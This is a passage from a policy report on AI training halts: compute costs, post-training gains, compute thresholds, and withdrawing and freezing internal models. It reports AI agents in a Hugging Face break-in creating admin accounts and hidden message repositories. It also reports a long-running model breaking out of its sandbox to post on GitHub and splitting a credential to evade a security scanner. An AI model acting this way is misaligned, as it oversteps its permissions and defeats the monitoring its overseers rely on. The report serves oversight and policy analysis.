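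If a restart used up a full hour of training, as Reflection AI counts it, its cost would rise from $46,000 to $274,000. That is still about 0.3 percent of the cost of two idle weeks, so the speed of the restart makes little financial difference in a long halt.

A company that owns its chips would lose less. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of training runs in two ways: from rental prices, and from the hardware's declining value plus electricity. The estimates from rental prices were about twice as high on average. If that ratio still holds, the two weeks would cost an owner about $46 million, most of it money already spent on chips.

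All these figures for a two-week pause also assume that every chip sits idle, which is unlikely. A company can use the chips to serve customers or, as OpenAI did during its pause, to run smaller training jobs and tests. Developers can evidently switch chips to other work partway through a run, since Reflection AI used its cluster for other purposes for a total of 1.7 days during pretraining. If a company moved 80 percent of its chips to equally valuable work, the $92 million would fall to about $18 million.

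The replacement work will usually be worth less to the company, since otherwise the company would already be doing it. Redirecting a chip therefore costs the company the difference in value between the two uses. When chips are scarce, even the second-best use may be valuable. 정 attributes the rise in H100 prices to a shortage of newer chips. The $92 million is therefore an upper bound on the cost of idle chips at that price, although it leaves out the cost of finishing the model later.

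Leaving 100,000 H100s idle for two weeks would cost less than 2 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget for 2024. A company of OpenAI's size can afford one such halt, though a smaller developer might not be able to.

Short halts can become expensive if they happen often. Suppose a false alarm stops a run on 100,000 H100s for an hour while staff investigate. The idle hour costs $274,000 and the restart adds $46,000, for a total of $320,000. One such alarm a day for three months would cost about $29 million and take up nearly 5 percent of the run's time. A rule that pauses a run whenever monitors flag a possible problem therefore needs monitors with few false alarms, or a way to stop only the suspicious part of the work.

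### Delay, the lead and idle staff

Using the chips for other work during a pause saves money, but a two-week pause still delays the model by about two weeks, unless research done in the meantime lets the company train it faster. The company earns revenue from the model later and has to wait longer to use it in its own research. If AI is speeding up research quickly, the delay to research could cost the company more than idle chips would.

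A delay shrinks a company's lead only if its rivals keep working. If a law paused all American frontier runs for the same two weeks, each company would still pay for its idle chips and get its model later, but none would fall behind another American company because of the pause. American companies could still lose ground to Chinese developers.

A halt can also leave staff with less to do. For four earlier models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development costs and hardware for 47 to 67 percent. By those proportions, a company spends about 40 cents to just over a dollar on staff for each dollar of hardware. If the hardware costs an owner $46 million over two weeks, the staff would cost roughly $20 million to $48 million. Companies have since bought far more chips, so these proportions may be out of date.

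Few of these people would be idle. They can analyze the paused model, prepare data, repair the fault that caused the halt or, like the employees Anthropic reassigned, move to safety and security work. Their salaries are a cost of the halt only to the extent that this work is worth less than what they would otherwise have done. A company that has neglected its security might gain from moving staff to it.

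### Resuming after a long pause

A pause doesn't damage the model, because the stored weights and optimizer state don't change. Frequent interruptions don't seem to harm it either. Salpekar and colleagues trained small models on 256 GPUs while repeatedly removing and re-adding groups of them. Progress fluctuated for a while after each removal, but the finished models were about as good as those trained without interruption. Meta could not afford to repeat this experiment at full scale.

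These studies mostly concern interruptions of minutes or hours. Over several weeks, the systems around a checkpoint can change as engineers update software, replace faulty chips and move jobs between data centers. Even with the same starting settings, different generations of hardware can produce different random numbers, so the resumed run may not follow exactly the same course. Reflection AI treats new low-level code or a move to another cluster as a change to the training method, and first trains a series of smaller models to check that the change does not affect their loss. It also checks for spikes in the results that could indicate corrupted data.

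Such checks could take much longer than the restart itself. A developer can avoid some of them by storing the exact software with the checkpoint. Reflection AI kept one version of its code for the whole run, apart from selected fixes, and packaged it so that the job could restart with the same software. But after a security halt, a developer has to change the software, because restoring the old version would also restore the weakness. The changes can introduce new faults. Wan and colleagues warn that when a run fails just after an update, engineers cannot easily tell whether the new code or the hardware caused the failure.

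In RL, a task attempt becomes stale when the model that produced it differs too much from the model now in training. DeepSeek limits the share of stale attempts and ignores the parts that are too old. The weights don't change during a pause, so attempts from just before a two-week halt are no staler afterward if the developer resumes from the same checkpoint. They become stale if the developer goes back to an earlier checkpoint or retrains the model to correct its behavior.

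The tasks can still go out of date. An agent may have been halfway through a job that depended on a website or software package that has since changed. After a break-in, the developer will probably also restrict the agents' internet access or change what earns a reward, and training on attempts made under the old rules could then reinforce the wrong behavior. Discarding those attempts would waste some computing, but far less than repeating the run.

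After a very long pause, the developer may not want to resume the run. If its researchers have found a much better way to train the model in the meantime, starting over could be cheaper than finishing the old run. Much of the money spent on the old run would then be wasted, which would add to the cost of the pause. The risk is greatest when a long pause begins near the end of a run, and a company can avoid it by pausing before the run starts.

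## Whether stopping pretraining still matters

A company that stops pretraining can't make a new base model, but it can keep improving its existing ones. It can give them more RL, more time on each task and better tools, and it can train them on their own best outputs. If these methods add enough capability, a halt limited to pretraining will barely slow the company down.

### How models improve after pretraining

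Models with the same pretraining loss started from base models of about the same strength, so any difference in their abilities must come mostly from later work. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the approximate loss of four OpenAI models and their scores on a general capability index, drawing on Kaplan's post about pacing:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
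| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The o3 model scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost identical pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning (RL). GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scored below o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

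Some of the gain comes from inference, because o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference on a task can give the same improvement in performance as three to ten times as much pretraining. The benefit usually levels off after inference has grown by a factor of a few hundred or a few thousand.

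The effect of tools is harder to separate from that of other changes. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on several measures at about the time companies expanded RL and inference and taught models to reason in writing. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, part of the recent improvement depends on tools and repeated attempts, which a company can add without pretraining.

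A company can also turn extra inference into a permanent improvement:

1. It lets a model spend far more inference than usual on each problem, which produces better answers.
2. It trains a new model to give those better answers directly, without the extra inference.
3. It repeats both steps with the new model.

Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification. Google DeepMind used it for AlphaGo Zero, which began with no knowledge of Go. In each round, the system played 25,000 games against itself while searching through possible moves, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days, with a rating of 5,185. The best human players at the time had ratings in the low 3,000s.

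A game of Go has a clear winner, so the training process always had a reliable measure of good play. Software can check answers in mathematics and programming, but not in most other work. In October 2025, Ord knew of no company that had made the method work for language models, and warned that it might stop producing gains after a few rounds.

### What more inference does to compute thresholds

Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's AI safety law. Ord argues that inference affects such thresholds differently depending on whether a company uses it during training or at deployment.

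Using more computing on each request once a model is deployed weakens the training thresholds, because this extra inference doesn't count as training. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Companies can also spread inference over many smaller data centers, so inspectors who watch only the largest sites would miss some of it. But a model that needs this much inference is expensive to run. If each task takes 100 times as much computing, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, which limits the model's immediate impact.

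Inference during training means using the extra computing to produce better training data. This computing does count toward the thresholds, but Ord points out that crossing the EU's threshold leads to oversight only when the company places the model on the EU market. Until then, a company could run many rounds of amplification and distillation without outsiders knowing. A ban on new pretraining runs would not stop this, since every round can start from a model the company already has.

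*The Inference Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, makes the same objection to thresholds and raises two more problems. Companies test models with a fixed amount of inference, so a developer might judge a paused checkpoint safe to use and later find that it can do more when it reasons for longer. The reasoning may also be hidden, or may not reflect how the model reached its answer, which makes auditing harder. The paper recommends testing models with different amounts of inference and keeping logs of their reasoning in regulated uses.

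Thresholds still have defenders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. In work for a MIRI fellowship, Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared benchmark results for models trained with different amounts of computing. On a test of difficult science questions, one group of models needed 1.6 million tokens of inference to match models that had ten times as much training computing and used 111,300 tokens. That is about 14 times as many tokens. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts imply about 1.2.)

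Extending either figure over three steps, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, gives a total in the thousands or low tens of thousands. That is similar to Ord's 10,000, so the exchange rate doesn't refute Ord's example. The stronger objection is that inference stops helping before it reaches such multiples. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns to inference in every period studied, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given amount of inference.

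The amount of training also seems to matter more for hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much computing as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On an easier test, the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one. A company that relied on inference alone would therefore fall short on difficult research, the work that advocates of halts worry about most.

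Ruiloba Portilla found it harder to dismiss the concern about inference during training. The cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, although the estimates vary enormously. Cheap inference makes training data cheap to generate, but public benchmark results don't show whether companies are using that data to train one model after another. MIRI's proposal partly covers this case with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. By Ord's figures, xAI used about a thousand times that much to post-train Grok 4.

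### The share of computing that pretraining uses

Roughly 10 percent of OpenAI's 2024 research computing budget went to final training runs, which included post-training as well as pretraining. xAI reportedly used about as much computing for Grok 4's RL as for its pretraining. If OpenAI had divided its final runs the same way, their pretraining would have taken only about 5 percent of its research computing budget.

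MiniMax's higher share, 22.6 percent, depends heavily on the estimated cost of training one model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put that cost between $5 million and $51 million, and their median estimate makes up about 40 percent of MiniMax's spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share would be at least 12.2 percent, close to Z.ai's.

These estimates probably understate what a ban on large runs would stop. They count a large run as exploration if the company never released the model. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. And the data end in 2025, before OpenAI's recent progress in pretraining.

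### Pretraining is productive again

When Ord wrote in 2025, reports from leading companies suggested that larger pretraining runs were bringing only modest gains. OpenAI's own figures have since made that view look out of date. In November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. To calculate the loss, the company gives a model text that it did not see in training and records the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next:

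loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to token *i*. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI measured its models on its own code.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. An unreleased model had reached 0.732, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). If OpenAI calculates loss per token with natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent, and the unreleased model gave it 48 percent.

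In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in six weeks as it did in ten months at the old rate.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 would have taken OpenAI about 17 months at the old rate, but would take two and a half months at the new rate. A straight line through less than a year of data is weak evidence about the next year, but a halt to pretraining in late 2026 clearly interrupts more progress than one in 2024 would have.

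How long the faster rate lasts depends on its cause. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining still has room to improve. gw (2026), in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems and applied its accumulated research all at once, using computing power it had already acquired. In that case, loss may fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up this backlog. Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little unseen text to test on.

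If gw is right, OpenAI has already been through something like a long pause in pretraining, though not by choice. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training. Its models became much more useful during those years, and once pretraining began to improve again, the loss fell quickly. This suggests that stopping pretraining for a year or two would not stop capabilities from rising, and that a company could make up much of the missed progress afterward.

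### Why a six-week delay may gain only two or three days

The AI Futures Project has used its forecasting model to estimate how much time different halts would gain. It measures most of the delays at two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher performs at the level of the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland gives these median delays for waiting periods:

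| Waiting period after each model | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, in the model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay gains a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

A company that stopped all its research for 42 days would reach every later milestone about 42 days late. If it lost only a share *s* of its normal progress for *d* days, it would fall behind by about *s* × *d* days. A delay of two to three days therefore implies that the company loses 5 to 7 percent of its normal progress during the 42 days the run is paused.

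The loss is small because nearly all other research continues, including RL on existing models, and the delayed run can start with better methods and data.

Better data may be especially valuable, and a company can easily keep collecting and filtering text while a pretraining run is on hold. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, while better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their training runs used about a millionth of the computing set as the EU's threshold, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

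A waiting period gains more time than a single delay because it applies again to every new model. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI needs six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days if research stopped during each one. The actual delay would be shorter because research continues with the previous model, which is usually only slightly weaker.

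In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. Superintelligence is more model generations away than automated research is, so more waits add up along the way.

These estimates depend on generous assumptions about the rule. Lifland assumed the 60- to 90-day waiting period would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid some of the delay by making many small improvements.

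The forecasts also depend on how quickly AI can take over research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes one assumption in a model based on the AI Futures Project's. It assumes that AI improves more slowly at judging whether an experimental result will be valuable in practice, because this is hard to measure. The change moves the forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI from June 2027 to February 2029, a delay of 20 months, which is far longer than any in the table. Slower automation would probably also reduce the effect of a waiting period, because the newest model would contribute less to research.

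The most important way to make a pretraining delay more effective would be to stop the experiments too, which would bring the delay closer to six weeks. The research compute cap that Larsen and Dean propose works partly this way, and they estimate it would gain a year.

A pretraining delay would also gain more time if RL on existing models stopped producing improvements, because the company would then need a better base model to make progress. Ord considers RL extremely inefficient for frontier models and notes that Grok 4 does not seem to have improved much despite its large RL run. However, the scores of o1 and o3 and OpenAI's progress before 2026 suggest that RL can keep producing improvements. Nobody outside the companies knows how much more RL could improve the much stronger base models of late 2026.

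### The stage a halt has to cover

A halt meant to slow capabilities has to include post-training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it is plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher. That system could probably develop still more capable AI despite a limit on pretraining.

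They would still welcome such a limit as part of a broader slowdown. It would create an overhang of unused training methods, but the benefit of the extra time could outweigh the harm from a later burst of progress, and companies might lift the limit gradually or not at all.

A limit on pretraining alone could also make development more dangerous. oaoage reports Anthropic's warning that such a limit would push companies toward RL, which Lorica notes has its own alignment problems. A model in RL acts on its own and often uses tools, so it has more opportunities to cause harm during training than a model that only predicts text.

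If a halt stopped only RL, the company could spend the time pretraining a better base model, which OpenAI's record suggests has become very productive. This hardly matters in a two-week pause, since pretraining takes weeks or months. But in half a year, a company could finish a much stronger base model and begin RL on it as soon as the halt ended. A long halt therefore has to cover both pretraining and RL.

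Outsiders can detect pretraining more easily than RL, because a company can divide RL into smaller jobs and much of the computing looks like serving customers. A regulator that can reliably detect only pretraining could still stop a company from building a stronger base model, but not from improving the models it already has.

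## Withdrawing models that a company uses itself

A company can stop training a model while its staff continue to use it every day. To end that use, the company has to take away a tool that people and automated systems rely on and find every running copy.

### How much work depends on internal models

Internal models write and review code, run experiments, generate training data and monitor other models. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers used the company's coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it expected models to soon do most security work, including defense against other models.

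The published figures on this dependence measure different things. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview gave its employees an average fourfold gain in productivity. Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for every day that people worked, which is a measure of the amount of work done. METR looked at the result of the work, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

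If the fourfold gain is relative to working without AI, employees who lost every model would produce a quarter of what they produce now. OpenAI's figure implies about the same drop, because the company would lose the agents' three days of output and keep the researchers' one. Progress on new models would probably slow by less, since it also depends on computing power. METR's estimate can't show how much less, because Anthropic's staff were already using AI a year earlier.

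Anthropic's dependence on its own models has grown quickly. In February, the company judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research. By November, the company said it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

Codex went down without warning for 68 minutes on September 25, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI黑色星期五！Codex全面宕机，硅谷码农提前“过节”* (2026). A developer at the software company Databricks, who had four long tasks running, gave up and went to the gym. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, at first thought his flight's wifi was the problem. These are anecdotes about a short outage, but Clark's mistake suggests that OpenAI's own staff use the same service as its customers.

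People can notice that a model is gone and switch to another, but an automated process that requests a particular model will fail or wait unless an engineer has specified a replacement. If that process checks code or filters training data overnight, work that depends on it may be stuck the next morning.

Withdrawal is riskiest when the model also monitors other models. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's monitors covered "a significant majority of internal coding agent usage," according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If a company shuts down the model behind such monitors, the remaining agents keep working without supervision. To prevent this, it can move the monitoring to another model first, stop those agents too, or let the monitor keep running without tools, since a monitor mainly needs to read. OpenAI's suspension in July allowed the last option,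 because it applied only to runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access.

### The steps of a withdrawal

A complete withdrawal has four steps:

1. The company revokes access, so that staff and automated systems can't give the model new work.
2. It stops the agents that are already running, which may otherwise continue for hours or days.
3. It moves the work to an earlier model.
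4. It checks that no copy of the model is still running anywhere.

In an emergency the company would stop the agents first and deal with the lost work later.

OpenAI's technical report on the break-in describes how the company withdrew the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. Ending the agents' jobs was not enough, because the agents had changed the systems around them. On July 20, OpenAI's staff shut down six sets of programs the agents had started and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. They also disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used to exchange messages. Any of these could have helped a later agent regain access.

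| Date in July 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19–20 | Stopped the active runs of the cybersecurity evaluation, then blocked it from running at all |
| 23 | Had reports that every job using the model's family was shut down, and locked the weights |
| 25 | Stopped all training and inference for the model and for models derived from it |
| 29 | Found another checkpoint from the same family, which had little traffic, and shut it down |

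The last check took the longest. OpenAI found the leftover checkpoint six days after the reports that everything had stopped, during a company-wide response that included outside security experts. A lightly used copy is easy to miss because it occupies few chips. If a regulator had accepted the company's word on July 23, it would have wrongly believed that the withdrawal was complete.

The derived models also made the withdrawal larger. A company that trains several models from one checkpoint may have to stop them all if that checkpoint already had the fault. To do this quickly, it needs a record of which checkpoint each model came from.

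### How OpenAI suspended and restored internal use

OpenAI had withdrawn a different model from its staff earlier in 2026. That model could work alone for very long periods and was available only to a limited group. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives examples of what went wrong. OpenAI told the model to post some results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated test environment and then posted the results on the public site GitHub. In another task, it split a password-like credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognize it.

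OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then retested the model in a few of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than the old ones, so OpenAI restored limited access.

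The evidence for restoring access was thin. OpenAI used a small set of situations, and it acknowledges that a model may not repeat its misbehavior in a replay. The safeguards also missed a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end. The command timed out before it ran, and OpenAI rated the incident low severity.

This withdrawal was fairly easy because few people could have depended on the model, but it fixed the problem in only one place. OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents did not cover the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

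The July suspension of inference in the research clusters was much broader. OpenAI soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then examined each workload. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. Of the Astra jobs it held back in August, OpenAI let safety and alignment work run first. On August 26, more than five weeks after the break-in came to light, some workloads were still "slowly resuming."

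OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." But other research and work on customer products continued, Fortune (2026) reported.

Restoring work one job at a time made sense because much of the fault lay in the research environment. The same model could be safe in one job and dangerous in another, depending on what it could access. Putting safety work first also let researchers study the problem before the rest of the company resumed using the model. However, this order gives staff a reason to describe their work as safety research, and some safety experiments are among the most dangerous, such as testing whether a model will break out of its environment, which requires giving it the chance to try.

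OpenAI suspended training and tool use again after the September escape because its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to a company statement quoted by IANS. On October 23, OpenAI announced that it had resumed RL training and internal use and had barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The company therefore went about four weeks without much of the work that its best models normally do.

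Before resuming, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new security boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes agents that looked for ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. If these were the models it had suspended, the test was an exception to the suspension. A ban on every use would have prevented the test, and weaker models might have missed the same weaknesses. A rule on withdrawal should therefore allow supervised testing but limit where it takes place and who can approve it.

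### Waiting before internal use begins

Withholding a new model from staff is easier than withdrawing it later, because nobody has built anything on it yet and projects continue with the previous model. When Anthropic limited the full internal deployment of one frontier model in 2026 until it had done more testing, it gave up a productivity gain that its staff had not yet come to expect.

Anthropic has made this kind of delay a rule. It waits 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier for research meant to make later models more capable. Other models are exempt, and safety researchers can use a new model from the first day. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and Constantin reports that it may grow longer.

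Amodei proposes that a law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. He wants the wait to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding, and the successor does the same. AI companies have for years used models for more ordinary tasks that also speed up development, such as writing code to filter data. In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei says he wants a principled way to draw a line between these extremes. Gould and Bostock quote him comparing the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

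The proposed law would set this limit by time instead of by task. During the wait, the company could not use the new model to improve future models, even in ordinary ways. Afterward, it could use the model for nearly anything. A regulator would not have to judge how much human involvement is enough, but someone would still have to decide what counts as improving a future model. For example, an engineer might use the new model to repair a storage system that serves both customers and training runs. A company could avoid many such disputes by not using the new model on shared code during the wait.

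Anthropic's wait begins after training, but its staff used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos before they were finished. A model could therefore help improve its successor for weeks before the wait began. To prevent this, a law would have to cover snapshots of unfinished models too, or restart the wait with each substantially improved snapshot.

How long a wait should be depends partly on how long it takes to find a serious fault. During the training that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent left its first unauthorized message for other agents on May 12. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover what the agents had done came 68 days later, on July 19. A 14-day or 60-day wait starting on May 12 would have ended before that alert, but a 90-day wait would not have. This is only one case, and better monitoring might have shortened the time considerably. OpenAI says its current monitors would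 have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Waiting alone won't reveal every fault. OpenAI's tests before deployment missed the problems with its long-running model, which the company discovered because staff were using it. A company that locked a new model away for 90 days might not discover such faults until staff began using it. The wait is more useful if a few people use the model under close supervision for work that can't affect its successors, which Anthropic's rule permits.

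Even a well-designed waiting period slows AI progress only modestly, with modeled delays of weeks to months. It may be more useful for keeping a model away from important systems until the company has had time to find the model's faults.

### When the previous model is not enough

A company that withdraws a model can usually fall back on the one before it, which is often only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock expect waiting periods to gain little time for this reason, but it also makes withdrawal cheaper. The share of staff output that a company loses is roughly:

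loss = 1 − (productivity with the earlier model ÷ productivity with the withdrawn model)

Suppose a new model makes staff four times as productive as they would be without AI, and the previous model makes them three times as productive. If the company withdrew the new model, staff would lose a quarter of their output, or three and a half days' work over two weeks. If they had no earlier model, they would lose three quarters, or ten and a half days' work. All the numbers except the fourfold gain are invented, but they show why the size of the gap between models matters more than how much the company uses AI.

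Anthropic had to rely on its earlier models in June, when export controls barred all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone but kept its less powerful Claude models available. Anthropic continued operating for the nearly three weeks until it restored Fable, which is some evidence that a company can fall back on earlier models when the problem is limited to its newest ones.

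Falling back to an earlier model does not help if that model has the same fault. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, so moving all the work from the research model to Sol would have left some of the danger in place. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such tests. Sol might therefore have been an acceptable replacement, but only with safeguards that the research environment lacked.

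An earlier model can also be too weak to replace the withdrawn one. If the withdrawn model was monitoring other advanced models, its predecessor may not recognize their deceptive behavior. A company that expects AI to defend it against other AI would weaken its defenses by withdrawing the model, perhaps during an attack. The company would also have to stop the agents it could no longer monitor properly, so withdrawing one model could mean withdrawing several.

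The gap is larger when a new model can do a kind of work that earlier models could not. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour getting around restrictions that had made older models give up. That persistence was dangerous, but it also made the model useful for hard problems. If a company reorganizes its research around tasks that take an agent several days, an older model may not be able to complete them, and the loss from withdrawing the new model would be much greater than an estimate based on the formula's average.

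Long waits also make the fallback worse. With a nine-month waiting period, one of the options the AI Futures Project proposed, researchers would have to use a model that could be several releases old. Such a rule is meant to have this effect, but the effect also gives the company a stronger reason to evade the rule. A company may also have moved the older model's chips to other work, or changed its software so that the model no longer runs. In those cases, the company has no fallback until engineers get the older model running again.

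### Keeping withdrawal cheap

A company can prevent much of this trouble, most simply by introducing new models gradually. If ten teams use a model under supervision for a month, withdrawing it affects only those teams, and the company learns which of their tasks an older model can still do.

Engineers can also write automated processes that don't depend on one model. A process would request "the current code reviewer," for example, and a central list would determine which model that is. To withdraw a model, the company would change the list once instead of searching thousands of programs for the model's name. Engineers would still need to test each process with the older model, which may respond differently to the same instructions.

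Stopping agents quickly requires a record of what every job is doing. According to its technical report, OpenAI is building tools that can find and halt evaluations across the company by job type, agent type or task. It is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if on-call staff didn't respond to an alert, and it plans to specify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. The same tools would be useful for coding agents and other everyday internal use, where a model may have far more users than in evaluations.

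The company should keep its monitoring separate from the models it may have to withdraw. It could run a second monitor on a model from a different family and regularly compare what the two monitors detect. This takes extra computing power, but it prevents one withdrawal from disabling both the model doing the work and the one monitoring it. Human expertise is also a backup, because people who review most changes to the training code can still maintain it when the model is gone. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose the share of changes that experts review, which would help outsiders judge whether the company could manage without the model.

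The company can't rely on any of these precautions until it has tried them. In a rehearsal, it would withdraw its newest model for a day, move the work to the previous one and record what failed. If output fell by 25 percent, as in the example above, a rehearsal each quarter would lose the company about one day of staff output a year. A waiting period provides some of the same practice, because researchers have to keep working with the older model each time a new one is ready. Lifland counts this practice among the benefits of Anthropic's 14-day experiment.

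Companies also need to rehearse for outside orders, which may not follow the divisions in their own plans. The June order distinguished between users by nationality. In response, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they could check users' nationality, how deeply they had built the models into their tools, and how they would keep operating without the models.

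A rehearsal would also give regulators useful figures, such as how long the company took to stop every copy and how many automated processes failed. A law could then set a deadline that companies had shown they could meet. OpenAI, which had not rehearsed this, took nine days to find and stop the last known copy after it linked its agents to the break-in.

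## Freezing or destroying the checkpoints of a halted run

A company that has stopped a model everywhere still has the files, which it can freeze or destroy. OpenAI froze the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it moved the model's family of checkpoints to restricted storage, removed copies from where researchers had kept them, and began replacing the encryption keys. It found the leftover checkpoint a day after the announcement. If OpenAI had decided to destroy the model instead, it might have declared the model gone while a copy was still running.

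### What a frozen checkpoint is good for

Freezing the checkpoints lets the company resume the run, for little more than the cost of a restart, if the alarm was false or engineers repair the fault. Storage is cheap, and the main expense of keeping the files is guarding them.

A frozen model is also evidence, although investigators can learn a lot from logs alone. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks its agents discussed on their improvised message board were among 198, out of 898 in the evaluation, that none of its models had ever solved. This pattern, which could be found without running the model, suggests that the agents turned to hacking largely because they were stuck. But logs record only what the model did, so researchers have to run it to learn whether it would have behaved differently with other instructions. Checkpoints from several points in training can also help them identify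 when a bad behavior began.

Investigators may need this evidence for a long time. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that, after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, it acknowledged dozens more incidents over the following two months. A company that destroyed a model in the first week could not test it when new incidents emerged in the eighth. Companies under investigation also generally have a legal duty to preserve relevant evidence.

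### What can go wrong with one

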